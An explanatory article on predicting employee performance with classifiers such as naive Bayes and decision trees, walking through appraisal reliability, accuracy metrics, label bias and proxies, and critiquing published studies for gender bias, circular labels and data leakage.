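# Predicting employee performance by algorithm, and the fairness risks in hiring and appraisal

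## Ratings, classifiers and protected groups

Employee performance prediction uses statistical methods to forecast how well a person will do a job, usually by predicting a rating. A researcher or an employer takes the ratings managers gave in past years, uses a program to find which facts about people went along with high and low ratings, and applies the pattern to people who don't have ratings yet. The practice is part of a wider field called talent analytics, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) dates to the 1920s. Personnel staff did the work mostly by hand until about 1970. Simple statistics such as correlation followed, and machine learning arrived around the 2010s.

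Employers use performance forecasts to decide whom to hire, promote and dismiss. A program trained on unfair ratings can reproduce the unfairness even when its forecasts match the recorded ratings, and much of the debate about these systems concerns this risk.

### What an appraisal is

A performance appraisal is an employer's periodic judgement of how well someone does their job, typically made by the line manager and usually recorded as a rating. *Mining Supervisor Evaluation and Peer Feedback in Performance Appraisals* (Palshikar, Pawar and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual steps. The employee writes a self-appraisal listing tasks and achievements, the supervisor adds criticism and suggestions, and colleagues contribute comments. At the large IT company in the study, managers judged people on 15 attributes, few of which have a natural unit of measurement. They included customer focus,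 taking ownership and withstanding pressure.

The United States Code's *Establishment of performance appraisal systems* (2011) requires federal agencies to use appraisals as a basis for training, rewarding, reassigning, promoting, demoting, retaining and removing employees. An agency that wants to remove someone for unacceptable performance must give 30 days' written notice and identify specific instances. Employers outside government use appraisals in much the same ways. The Institute for Employment Studies' *Performance Management* lists salary, promotion and termination among the evaluative functions of appraisal, in which the appraiser acts as a judge. Appraisals also have developmental functions, such as identifying training needs, in which the appraiser acts more like a coach.

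The US Office of Personnel Management concluded from experience that hard links between ratings and rewards had led "inexorably to inflated ratings". A manager who knows that a low rating will cost an employee a pay rise has a reason to rate them higher, whatever their work was like.

A rating is a judgement about output, not a measurement of it. Two supervisors often rate the same employee differently, even though two people counting the support tickets that employee closed last month should arrive at the same number. Congress allowed for this in the United States Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, whose current text requires standards that permit accurate evaluation on objective criteria, but only "to the maximum extent feasible".

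Researchers measure this disagreement by correlating the ratings that two supervisors give the same people. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the two sets of ratings, and 0 would mean none. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 independent samples and found a correlation of 0.65 overall, with 0.68 for non-managerial jobs and 0.57 for managerial ones. Under the usual interpretation, about a third of the variation in one supervisor's ratings reflects the supervisor or the occasion, and a second supervisor would not confirm it.

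Supervisors seem to agree less when they rate employees for the employer's own administrative purposes. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) put the correlation between supervisors' ratings at 0.61 when researchers collected them, but at 0.45 when they were administrative. Employers are most likely to train a program on administrative ratings, because those are the ones kept in personnel files. Even close agreement doesn't prove that ratings are correct, since two supervisors with the same prejudice will agree very well.

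### From a personnel file to a decision

An employer turns its files into training data by building a table with one row for each past employee. Most columns hold features, which are information about the person, such as job title or years of experience. One column holds the label, which is the outcome to predict, here the performance rating. A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples how to assign people to classes. The analyst trains it on some of the rows, called the training set, and keeps the rest as a test set. The classifier then predicts the ratings in the test set without seeing them, and the analyst compares its predictions with the ratings on file.

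In an invented example, a firm has data on 1,000 past employees, with 800 in the training set and 200 in the test set. It rates people from 1 to 5, and its analyst counts 4 and 5 as "high" and everything else as "not high". Maria Keller works there now as a support engineer. Her file lists a computing degree, six years of experience, two training courses in the past year, a contract for 28 hours a week and a latest rating of 3.

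The analyst removes Keller's name and turns the rest of her record into a row of features. The firm uses naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent within each class. It has learned how often each of Keller's feature values occurred among past employees with high ratings and among the others. From these frequencies it computes a probability of 0.31 that her next rating will be high. The analyst has set the cut-off at 0.5, so the prediction is "not high". The personnel department draws its promotion shortlist from people with a "high" prediction, so Keller is not on it.

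People chose where to split the rating scale, which columns to include, where to put the cut-off, and what to do with the list. The manager who reads the shortlist sees none of these choices, and nobody involved has looked at what Keller did this year.

### How to read an accuracy figure

The firm would want to know how far to trust the classifier. A confusion matrix sets its predictions for the test set against the labels on file:

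| | Predicted high | Predicted not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's rating high | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Manager's rating not high | 10 | 150 | 160 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that match the label, (20 + 150) out of 200, or 85%. Precision is the share of "high" predictions that were right, 20 out of 30, or 67%. Recall is the share of people with high ratings whom the classifier predicted to be "high", 20 out of 40, or 50%.

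Whether 85% accuracy is good depends on how unevenly the labels are distributed. A program that gave all 200 employees the most common label, "not high", would be right for 160 of them. This 80% accuracy is the majority-class baseline, and an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without it. The classifier is five percentage points more accurate than this rule, which uses no information about individual employees.

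Overall accuracy can also hide failure on a rare class. Palshikar and colleagues trained classifiers to sort 2,000 sentences from supervisors' assessments into strengths, weaknesses, suggestions and others. Only 103 described a weakness. A random forest reached 63.8% accuracy but found just 3.9% of the weaknesses, about four sentences. Naive Bayes had nearly the same accuracy, 64.6%, and found more of the weaknesses, but still only 15.5%. Employers who want to predict poor performance in order to dismiss people are usually looking for a rare class too.

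### Applicants, employees and work in progress

The data available to a classifier depends on when the employer uses it. For an applicant, the employer has a résumé listing education and earlier jobs, the job posting to match it against, and perhaps an interview. The applicant has no appraisal history with this employer, and the label the classifier would predict will exist only if the employer hires the person.

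Predicting a current employee's next rating is easier, because more data is available. Qin and colleagues list profiles, past appraisals, promotions and training records among the data that companies hold on their staff, and researchers have also used reporting lines. Past appraisals may well predict the next rating, particularly if the same manager will give it, but then that manager's bias enters the data twice, in the features and in the label.

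Some software scores current work rather than predicting future performance. It turns a record of activity into points, a rank or a warning. The record can include hours worked, keystrokes, calls and e-mails, internet use, location and customer ratings. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that asked workers about all of these. Such a score may not need a manager's rating, which removes one source of bias. But the employer then has no label to test the score against, and the score leaves out work that has no digital trace.

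### Protected groups, proxies and biased labels

A protected group is a group whose members share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, race, age or disability. If Keller's employer deleted the column for sex before training, her row would still contain the 28-hour contract, which could indirectly indicate her sex.

A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected trait even when the trait is left out of the data. If most part-time staff at a firm are women, contracted hours are a proxy for sex. Similarly, the year a person earned a degree indicates their approximate age. A proxy can also be legitimately relevant to the job, so an employer can't simply remove every feature that correlates with a protected trait.

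Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded label and true performance that differs between groups. If a manager marks down only part-timers, for work as good as anyone's, and the part-timers are mostly women, the ratings contain label bias. A manager who marks everybody down by one point creates no label bias, because the gap is the same for all. A system can pick up label bias by learning from a manager's ratings. Robert, Pierce and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations*, attribute much of the unfairness in such systems to biases that enter as the system learns from human behaviour or that are built in directly.

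An ordinary accuracy test can't detect this bias. Suppose that 12 of the 160 people in the test set without a high rating were women whose work deserved one, and that the classifier, having learned the bias from older ratings, predicted "not high" for all 12. The confusion matrix counts these as 12 correct predictions. The classifier's accuracy is 85% when measured against the ratings, but it would be 158 out of 200, or 79%, when measured against the work itself, assuming that every other rating was right. If the ratings are the firm's only record of performance, nobody there can calculate the second number.

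To apply the various fairness criteria, an analyst has to compare selection rates and error rates between groups, which requires data on who belongs to which group. Qin and colleagues found that many studies of employee data don't discuss gender or racial diversity, which makes it hard to assess fairness in those datasets.

### How widespread the tools are

Recent surveys count more than classifiers trained on past ratings, and their figures vary greatly with the definition used. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, uses the widest definition. Its study, *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (February 2025), surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that automates or supports management, whether or not it uses AI. According to the OECD's summary in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of US firms have tools to evaluate workers, compared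 with an average of 35% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 11% in Japan. These include tools that set targets or keep a leaderboard. Across all six countries, 23% of firms had tools to reward good performance and 14% had tools to sanction poor performance. The German labour ministry supports the programme behind the study, and the OECD has no product to sell.

Workers report much lower numbers. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues at the European Commission's research service analysed a survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries, with interviews conducted by the polling company Ipsos in late 2024 and early 2025. They found that 13% of workers receive automatic points or prizes for performance, 12% appear in automatic rankings, and 7% could automatically lose shifts if their rating fell below a minimum. The questions covered systems that act with little or no human input, a much narrower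 range than the OECD's. The OECD figures also count firms that have a tool, while the Commission's count workers who are subject to one.

The main recent American source on AI in particular is *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), by SHRM, the US professional association for human resources. In December 2025, 39% of the HR professionals in its sample worked in organisations that used AI in human resources, and 27% reported its use in recruiting. The text gives no overall figure for performance management. The findings call for some caution because SHRM sells courses and credentials in AI, did not weight the data, and gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

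The most quoted figures deserve the least weight. They come from a 2025 survey of 1,342 US managers commissioned by ResumeBuilder.com, a commercial résumé-writing site. About 60% said they relied on AI for decisions about the people who report to them. Going Concern's *ChatGPT Is Doing Performance Reviews and Deciding Layoffs Now* reported that 78% used AI to determine raises, 77% promotions and 64% terminations. These must be shares of the managers who already use AI, not of all managers, since only 60% relied on it for such decisions. Law and the Workplace's *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), a legal commentary, introduced the findings with "If a recent survey is to be believed" and reported that 20% of respondents let AI make decisions without human input often or all of the time.

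In much of this recent use, a manager asks a chatbot for help rather than using a classifier trained on the firm's own ratings. JPMorgan Chase now lets managers use AI to help write reviews, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025). In October 2026, TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reported a Headway survey of 1,000 managers, 33% of whom had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. A year earlier, 41% in what TechRadar calls a similar survey had used AI to draft or revise a review. The apparent fall may come from the difference in wording.

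## A Jordanian study of 130 IT employees

Data mining was still rare in personnel work when Al-Radaideh and Al Nagi (2012) published *Using Data Mining Techniques to Build a Classification Model for Predicting Employees Performance*. The two researchers, based in Jordan, collected questionnaires from 130 IT employees, including 37 at one company and 38 at another. They trained naive Bayes and two decision-tree algorithms, ID3 and C4.5, on this data. The study is small, but they published the rules from their decision trees in enough detail for a reader to work out by hand how such a model uses an employee's sex.

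### What the questionnaire recorded

The questionnaire covered people's work, such as their job title and years of experience, and also their age, gender, marital status and number of children, all four of which became features. Many countries forbid employers to discriminate by sex or age, and some also forbid it by marital status.

The lowest of the label's three classes was "Accomplish", with "Exceed" above it. Al-Radaideh and Al Nagi describe the label as the employee's performance "as informed or predicted". An informed rating could be one that a manager gave and somebody passed on, while a predicted rating would be an estimate of what the manager gave or might give. If employees supplied the estimates themselves, the label partly measures how highly they think of their own work. If men were also readier than women to put themselves in a higher class, the classifier would learn a difference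 in confidence as if it were a difference in performance.

An earlier Malaysian study, *Applying Data Mining Classification Techniques for Employee's Performance Prediction* by Jantan, Puteh and colleagues, took its labels from an employer's records instead. It used 655 records of evaluation marks from 2003 to 2008, and the label was whether the employee had been recommended for promotion. A recommendation is also somebody's judgement, but at least the organisation had actually made it. Gender was among the 33 features in this study too, and it appeared twice in the rules that C4.5 produced.

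### How naive Bayes reaches a prediction

Naive Bayes starts from Bayes' rule, which turns one conditional probability into another. The analyst wants to know how probable each rating is for a person with certain features. Bayes' rule gives this as

P(class | features) = P(class) × P(features | class) ÷ P(features)

The vertical bar means "given". P(class) is the prior, the share of all past employees who had that rating. P(features | class) is the likelihood, or how common this combination of features was among the people with that rating. P(features) is the same for every class, so Jurafsky and Martin (2026) drop it in their draft textbook chapter, *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, and choose the class with the largest product of prior and likelihood.

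The prior is easy to get, but the likelihood is hard to get because it requires counting how often each combination of feature values occurred with each rating. Six features with four possible values each can combine in 4,096 ways, and nearly all of these combinations will never have occurred in a company with 38 employees.

The independence assumption gets around this by turning the likelihood into a simple product:

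P(features | class) = P(feature 1 | class) × P(feature 2 | class) × … × P(feature n | class)

Each factor now concerns a single feature, and 38 people are enough to estimate it at least roughly. The method is called "naive" because of this assumption, which is false for personnel data. It would mean, for instance, that among people rated "Exceed", knowing that someone is married gives no information about how many children they have.

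To train the classifier, the program counts how many people had each rating and, within each rating, how many had each value of each feature. Langley and Sage (2013, originally 1994), in *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers*, call this learning "an almost trivial matter". The program doesn't search among possible models, and the order of the records makes no difference. The finished classifier is a table of proportions. Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, showed with medical data that a person can reproduce such a classifier's result from a printed table with basic arithmetic. An employee with access to the table could check a performance prediction in the same way.

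Estimating probabilities by counting causes a problem when a value never occurs in a class, as can happen in a small sample. If no past employee rated "Exceed" was a woman, the estimate of P(woman | Exceed) is zero. Naive Bayes multiplies its factors, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. The model could then never predict "Exceed" for a woman, even if everything else in her record matched the people in that class perfectly.

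The usual repair is add-one smoothing, also known as Laplace smoothing. The program adds one imaginary person to every count:

P(value | class) = (people in the class with that value + 1) ÷ (people in the class + number of possible values)

For a feature with two values, the denominator grows by two, so the proportions still sum to 1. Smoothing has little effect on a class with thousands of members but a large effect on a class with ten.

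### A worked example with 38 employees

One of the published sets of rules covers the company with 38 people. The example below treats the prediction of each rule as the employee's true rating. This is a simplification, because the tree may well have been wrong about some of them. It gives these counts:

| | Accomplish | Exceed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Men | 16 | 10 | 26 |
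| Total | 28 | 10 | 38 |

If naive Bayes predicted from gender alone, it would start with priors of 28/38 for "Accomplish" and 10/38 for "Exceed". The odds of "Accomplish" are therefore 2.8 to 1 before it uses any feature.

With smoothing, the proportion of women in the "Accomplish" class is (12 + 1) ÷ (28 + 2), or 0.433. In the "Exceed" class it is (0 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 0.083. The first proportion is 5.2 times the second. Multiplying the prior odds of 2.8 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of about 14.6 to 1 in favour of "Accomplish", so the classifier gives a woman a 94% probability of the lower rating.

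For a man, the proportions are 17/30 and 11/12, a ratio of 0.62. The odds of "Accomplish" are then 2.8 × 0.62, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 63%.

If gender were the only feature, a man and a woman would both receive the prediction "Accomplish". Once other features enter the product, a man needs evidence for "Exceed" a little stronger than 1.7 to 1 to reach that higher class, while a woman needs evidence stronger than 14.6 to 1, about eight times as much.

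Suppose, as an invented addition, that 5 of the 10 people in the "Exceed" class had a senior job title, and only 4 of the 28 in the "Accomplish" class. After smoothing, a senior title is three times as common in the "Exceed" class. A man with a senior title now has odds of about 0.6 to 1 for "Accomplish", so his prediction changes to "Exceed". A woman with the same title still has odds of almost 5 to 1 for "Accomplish". A second advantage of equal strength would lower her odds to 1.6 to 1, but the prediction would still be "Accomplish". She would need three such advantages to be predicted "Exceed", while the man needed only one.

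These figures depend heavily on how the zero is handled. In their program, Langley and Sage replace a zero proportion with the prior of the class divided by the number of training cases. Here that would be 10/38 divided by 38, or about 0.007. A woman's odds of "Accomplish" would then be about 173 to 1 instead of 14.6 to 1, from the same 38 people. At this company, the choice of method would decide how much a woman has to prove, though an analyst might regard it as a technical detail.

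They also depend on the simplification. If the tree had been wrong about just two of the 12 women, and their real rating was "Exceed", a woman's odds of "Accomplish" would fall from 14.6 to 1 to about 4 to 1, while a man's would stay near 1.7 to 1. A woman would then need evidence a little over twice as strong as a man's, rather than eight times. The example shows how the arithmetic treats a group that is missing from a class, but it can't establish how large the gap between women and men at this company was.

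### When features overlap

The independence assumption can widen such a gap. Langley and Sage give the extreme case of a feature that duplicates another. The same information then enters the product twice, which squares its ratio.

If the company's file also had a column for "Mr" or "Ms", it would add no information to the gender column. But naive Bayes would multiply a woman's odds of "Accomplish" by 5.2 again, raising them from 14.6 to about 76 to 1, while a man's odds would fall to almost even. A woman would then need evidence about 70 times as strong as a man's.

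Real features are seldom exact duplicates, but many overlap. Older employees tend to have more experience and are more likely to be married and have children. If a company tends to rate employees at one stage of life more highly, naive Bayes counts that preference several times, once through each of these features.

The resulting probabilities are overconfident. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, documentation for a widely used programming library, shows this on a dataset with two redundant features, where a version of naive Bayes "tends to push probabilities to 0 or 1". An employer who takes such an output literally, as a 97% chance of poor performance, is reading too much into it. Analysts can then adjust the probabilities to match how often each outcome occurred, and Garcia and colleagues found that one such adjustment helped on all three of their medical datasets. With performance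 ratings, though, the adjustment can only match the probabilities to the ratings on file, regardless of how those ratings were decided.

Overlap between features distorts the predicted probability more than the predicted class, because the class depends only on which side of the cut-off a person falls. Langley and Sage note that naive Bayes does surprisingly well on many datasets that seem to contain strong dependencies. But they also give an example of an error that more data can't fix. Naive Bayes can perfectly learn a class whose members have at least two of three features, but if one of those features appears twice in the data, it will always misclassify one of the eight possible combinations.

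Their remedy was to leave features out. The program starts with none and adds one at a time, choosing whichever most improves accuracy on the training data, and stops when any further addition would reduce accuracy. This tends to remove harmful duplicates. It does not protect women at the company in the example, because gender helps to match the past ratings there and the program would probably keep it.

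### The rule that put every woman in the lowest class

Al-Radaideh and Al Nagi relied mainly on decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of questions about a person, in which each answer determines the next question and the last answer determines the person's class. Every path through the tree is a rule of the form "if this and this, then that class".

The program chooses questions by calculating how much each would reduce uncertainty about the label. ID3 calls this reduction information gain. Uncertainty is zero when everyone in a group has the same rating and, with two ratings, reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the group is split evenly between them. For the 38 people in the table, it is 0.83 bits. Dividing them by gender leaves no uncertainty among the 12 women, who all have the same rating, and 0.96 bits among the men. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.66 bits, so the information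 gain from asking about gender is 0.17 bits.

C4.5 can correct this information gain for how the question splits people into groups. Jantan and colleagues explain that it divides the gain by the information in the answers. Without the correction, a feature with a different value for every person, such as a staff number, would look like a perfect predictor. For gender, the corrected figure is about 0.19.

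At the company with 38 people, one of the published rules predicted "Accomplish" for every woman. A decision tree stops splitting a group once everyone in it has the same label, so a woman's experience, degree and job title play no part in her prediction. The tree split the men further and predicted "Exceed" for 10 of the 26. If the company had drawn up a promotion list from these predictions, it would have contained 10 men and no women.

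Unlike the tree, naive Bayes with smoothing uses every feature for every person, so a woman with enough other evidence could still reach the higher class, even if she needed far more of it than a man. The disadvantage to women is easier to see in the tree, where it appears in a single line. In naive Bayes it is a ratio in a table, and a manager who sees only the final predictions could easily miss it.

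Trees can also represent combinations that naive Bayes can't, such as experience mattering for technicians but not for managers. But each question divides the data into smaller groups, so the later questions may be based on only a few people. Neither method is better in general. Langley and Sage compared the two on six datasets. They chose three on which naive Bayes had done better in earlier work, including one on breast cancer diagnosis, and three on which C4.5 had done better, including one on votes in Congress.

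If someone handed out ten "Exceed" ratings at random among 26 men and 12 women, all ten would go to men about once in 90 tries. That figure overstates the evidence for a real difference between men and women at this company, because the counts come from the tree's predictions rather than from actual ratings, and the program had searched many features for the one that gave the cleanest division. Even a real difference would have several possible explanations, all consistent with the same rule in the tree. The women may have held more junior posts, their managers may have rated them unfairly, or people may have answered the questionnaire differently.

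### Accuracy at the company of 38

For this company, naive Bayes had an accuracy of 65.8%, which corresponds to 25 of 38 people. Under the simplification in the worked example, 28 of the 38 were rated "Accomplish", so the majority-class baseline of always guessing "Accomplish" has an accuracy of 73.7%. That is three more correct predictions than naive Bayes made using all the features.

The comparison is rough because the true ratings may have been spread differently. If only 25 people had the most common rating, always guessing that rating would have scored exactly the same as naive Bayes. Chance also matters with so few people, since the usual margin of error around 25 correct predictions out of 38 is about 15 percentage points in either direction. The published result therefore gives no sign that naive Bayes had learned anything useful about this company, though it did not necessarily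 do worse than guessing. Later papers nonetheless reuse the study's figures.

A classifier could do worse than a constant guess because it has to estimate much more than which rating is most common. In the example, every proportion for the "Exceed" class is based on ten people, so one person with an unusual record shifts it by ten percentage points. Naive Bayes multiplies many of these unreliable proportions together, and overlapping features magnify any errors in them.

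Small studies often use 10-fold cross-validation. The analyst divides the records into ten parts, trains a model on nine and tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test. Jurafsky and Martin recommend it where a separate test set would be too small to be representative. It uses every record for both training and testing, but it doesn't add any records. At a company of 38, each part would hold three or four people, and on average only one of them would have an "Exceed" rating.

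### From employees to applicants

Al-Radaideh and Al Nagi intended their model to predict the performance of new applicants, but some of its features only fit existing employees. An applicant doesn't yet hold the job title and has no length of service at the company. Age, gender, marital status and number of children apply equally to employees and applicants, so the features that raise the most serious questions about discrimination are also the easiest to use in hiring. At the company of 38, the published rule would put every female applicant in the lowest class.

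Al-Radaideh and Al Nagi kept age, gender and marital status as features, although their own review of earlier work says that Chien and Chen (2008) considered all three and dropped them to avoid discrimination. Chien and Chen's paper, *Data mining to improve personnel selection and enhance human capital*, built rules for hiring engineers and managers at a semiconductor company by relating personnel information to later performance and to whether people stayed.

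Chien and Chen also had experts in the field discuss the rules before turning them into a recruitment strategy. A rule that rejected every woman would have faced review by these experts, but no formal test of fairness. Leaving out gender prevents the crudest outcome, a rule that names women directly, but may not be enough, since proxies for gender can remain.

The Jordanian study's choice of features became common. Mellisa (2019) cites the study in *Building Data Mining Decision Tree Model for Predicting Employee Performance* and applies a decision tree to 3,126 clerks, cashiers, machine operators and similar staff at an Indonesian company, also to predict how applicants would perform. The features included gender, marital status and number of children. Accuracy on the test set was 85.6%, compared with 58.0% for always guessing the same rating, so this tree had clearly found a pattern in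 the ratings.

The tree did not use gender. Mellisa concludes that gender has no significant relation to performance at the company, but the result doesn't establish that. A tree leaves a feature out when other features divide the ratings better, and some of those may carry the same information. The tree did use marital status and number of children. One split grouped people with no children with those who had three, and separated both from people with one or two. There is no obvious reason why that grouping would predict how well someone operates a machine, and it looks more like an accident of the sample.

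The strongest feature was the type of contract. Of the permanent employees in the training data, 96.6% had a good rating, and Mellisa suggests that people work harder once they have a permanent job. The company could just as well be giving permanent contracts to people it already rates highly. In either case, contract type is useless for hiring, because applicants don't have a contract yet.

The tree also underrated people more often than it overrated them. In the test set, it predicted "bad" ratings for 71 of the 350 people with good ratings, and "good" ratings for only 16 of the 253 with bad ones. If the company had used the tree to screen these same people as applicants, with the same errors, it would have rejected more than four good workers for every poor one it accepted.

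## Studies that report more than 90 per cent accuracy

Several later papers report much higher accuracy than the 65.8% that Al-Radaideh and Al Nagi obtained with naive Bayes in Jordan. *Employee Performance Prediction Using Naïve Bayes* (Jayadi, Firmantyo and colleagues, 2019) reports 95.48% with the same method, and other researchers have reported 98.56% and 100%. These figures are weak evidence that anyone can predict performance that well. Some probably come from teaching datasets rather than a real workforce. In other cases the inputs effectively contained the answer, or the program predicted something other than a manager's rating.

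### The 310 employees

Fadhil (2021), in *Hybrid of K-means clustering and naive Bayes classifier for predicting performance*, describes the data of Jayadi and colleagues as covering 310 employees, with 28 parameters each. An accuracy of 95.48% is consistent with 296 correct predictions and 14 errors. Fadhil does not report where the data came from or how many employees received each rating. Without those counts, readers cannot compare this accuracy with that of always predicting the most common rating.

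The 310 employees in Jayadi's data probably come from a teaching dataset. Rich Huebner and Carla Patalano created the "Human Resources Data Set" for their graduate course on HR metrics and analytics, according to *7 HR Data Sets for People Analytics*, a guide from AIHR, a company that sells HR training. The set has gone through several versions, and van Vulpen, in *9 HR Datasets to Practice Your People Analytics Skills*, lists columns that appear only in a later one. Bajhzer, Alsenani and colleagues (2026), in *ANN-Based Employee Performance Prediction*, used what appears to be a recent version, with 311 employees and 36 columns. An earlier version with 310 employees and 28 columns would match the description of Jayadi's data exactly, though a match in size would not prove that the data came from this set.

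Bajhzer and colleagues trained a neural network on their version and reached 96.81% accuracy, with three errors in a test set of 94 people. They don't state the baseline, but their results for each rating set a lower limit on it. At least 66 of the 94 people were rated "Fully Meets", so giving everyone that rating would have been right at least 70% of the time.

The network's three errors were all on people with low ratings. Four people in the test set were rated "Needs Improvement" and two were on a performance improvement plan, the lowest class. The network classified only three of these six correctly. For an employer who wants to identify poor performers, that result is more informative than the overall accuracy of 96.81%.

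Bajhzer and colleagues also found a strong correlation in the data between the rating and the employee number, which has no obvious connection with how well someone works. Perhaps whoever built the dataset numbered the rows partly by rating. Bajhzer and colleagues removed the employee number, but they don't list PerfScoreID among the columns they removed. Judging by its name, that column is the rating in numerical form. If it stayed in, the network's inputs included the rating it was meant to predict. There is some evidence that it didn't stay in, because when they combined the two features most closely related to the rating, they chose lateness and salary rather than PerfScoreID.

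### Predicting clusters instead of ratings

Fadhil reports 98.56% accuracy on the 310 employees, three percentage points more than Jayadi and colleagues. But Fadhil replaced the original ratings with new labels created by k-means, an algorithm that sorts people into groups with similar features. Naive Bayes was then trained to predict each employee's group.

The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, where k is the number of groups the analyst wants. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving.

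Suppose a firm has eight employees, with 1, 2, 3, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 years of experience, and its analyst asks for two groups. If the centres start at 1 and 2, only the person with 1 year is closer to the first centre. The other seven average 8.4 years, so the second centre moves there. The people with 2, 3 and 4 years are now closer to the first centre and change groups. The centres move to 2.5 and 12.5, and nobody changes groups again, so the algorithm has separated newer from longer-serving staff.

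Suppose managers gave high ratings to two people in each group. The analyst discards these ratings, labels each of the eight people "group A" or "group B", and trains naive Bayes to predict the label from years of experience. The model gets all eight right because experience defined the groups. If the analyst then called group B "high performers", this would match the managers' ratings for only four of the eight people, no better than chance.

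The classifier would still score 100% if the analyst reassigned the managers' ratings at random, because the calculation never uses them. Its accuracy measures how well naive Bayes can reproduce the k-means clusters from the same features. This is an easy task, and doing it well provides no evidence about employee performance.

In Fadhil's defence, the clusters might happen to resemble the ratings. The paper also reports an accuracy for k-means alone, 96.20% on the 310 employees and 70.11% on the Jordanian data, but doesn't explain what the clusters were compared with. If they were compared with the original ratings, they matched much less well in the Jordanian data than in the data on the 310 employees. The combined method could then score 80% on the Jordanian data, higher than the clusters did, only because a prediction counts as correct when it matches the cluster, even if the manager's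 rating was different.

The comparison with earlier work is therefore meaningless. Fadhil sets the new figures beside the accuracies earlier researchers obtained when predicting ratings, and presents the difference as an improvement.

Some of the numbers are also wrong or unexplained. Fadhil attributes the 65.8% to all 130 people in the Jordanian study, but Al-Radaideh and Al Nagi obtained it at the company with 38. No whole number of people out of 130 gives 65.8%. The 98.56% doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 310 either. Fadhil may have tested on a different number of people, but the paper doesn't give the size of the test set.

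### A label calculated from the features

A label is circular when the analyst calculates it from the same features that the classifier receives. *Application of the Naïve Bayes Algorithm for Employee Performance Prediction* (Hanani, Lailiyah and Yulindawati, 2025) gives a clear example from TVRI, Indonesia's public broadcaster. It reports a lower accuracy, 83%, but includes the formula for the label, so the problem is easy to check.

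The researchers worked with 119 records from TVRI's station in East Kalimantan. They wanted to avoid judging people on attendance alone, so they combined it with an official assessment of whether each employee had met their targets:

score = 0.30 × share of days present + 0.70 × target score

The target score is 1 for an assessment of "Excellent", 0.67 for "Good" and 0.5 or less for anything lower. A total of 0.85 or more gives the label "Excellent", a total from 0.70 to below 0.85 gives "Good", and anything lower gives "Needs Improvement".

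The classifier received the target assessment as a feature, along with the number of days present and the total number of days. It therefore had everything that goes into the label. Working through the formula gives a complete set of rules:

| Target assessment | Days present | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 50% or more | Excellent |
| Excellent | Less than 50% | Good |
| Good | 77.8% or more | Good |
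| Good | Less than 77.8% | Needs Improvement |
| Lower than Good | Any | Needs Improvement |

Anyone with this table could label all 119 records correctly. Naive Bayes got 30 of the 36 test cases right (83%), compared with 20 for always guessing "Good". The 83% measures how well naive Bayes approximates a formula that the researchers already had. The model missed five of the 12 people labelled "Needs Improvement", predicting "Good" for all five.

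Hanani and colleagues openly use the target assessment as both a feature and part of the label. They argue that meeting targets is central to good performance, so the model should include it. That is a good reason to include targets in an appraisal, but a classifier is useful for forecasting only if it can predict the appraisal before the employer has the information that determines it.

The formula could also disadvantage some employees. The data records leave, official duty and study days separately from normal attendance. If these days count towards the total, someone with a "Good" target assessment who was on leave for a quarter of the period would have 75% attendance and receive the label "Needs Improvement". A woman returning from maternity leave could fall into the lowest class this way, and a classifier would be scored as correct for predicting that.

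### A pay rise that reveals the rating

Leakage occurs when the features include information that contains the label or was derived from it. A circular label is one form. A more common form is a feature that the employer records after giving the rating, and partly because of that rating.

Kandil, Mosaad and Haggag (2024), in *Mining Model for Employees Performance Prediction*, report 100% accuracy for a decision tree and 99% for naive Bayes on a popular IBM dataset with 1,470 rows. The dataset's entry in OpenML, a public data catalogue, describes it as "a fictional data set created by IBM data scientists" (*IBM-HR-Analytics-Employee-Attrition--Performance*, 2022). Kandil and colleagues call the dataset comprehensive but don't mention that the employees are invented.

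A decision tree can only score 100% if some feature or combination of features separates the ratings perfectly. In this dataset, that feature is very likely the percentage pay rise. Only two of the four possible ratings occur, 3 and 4, and pay rises range from 11% to 25%. In five sample rows posted by the GitHub user MonikaPdb, the four people with rises of 11% to 15% have a rating of 3, and the one with a rise of 23% has a 4. If the whole dataset follows this pattern, the pay rise alone would be enough to predict everyone's rating. Five rows are too few to confirm this or to locate the cut-off.

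Someone who prepared the data for predicting performance seems to have noticed the problem. According to the catalogue entry MaRDI portal's *ibm-employee-performance* (2022), a version uploaded on 30 May 2022 had 34 columns and one uploaded two days later had 33. The entry lists the pay rise among the columns removed from the later version.

In a real company, the link would arise because a manager rates an employee and the company then sets the pay rise accordingly. R Documentation's *performance*, which describes another fictitious dataset of 1,470 employees, notes that the recorded rise may be a merit increase. Kandil and colleagues instead conclude that a higher percentage rise makes an employee more productive. They also recommend the model for reducing the risks of hiring, although an applicant hasn't yet had a pay rise from the employer.

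Their treatment of gender is a more serious problem for fairness. They call gender one of the key influences on performance, but the evidence they give beside this claim is that 60% of the people in the dataset are men. A headcount can't show that men and women perform differently. Even if the ratings did differ by gender, the difference would come from how IBM's staff generated the data, because the employees are fictional.

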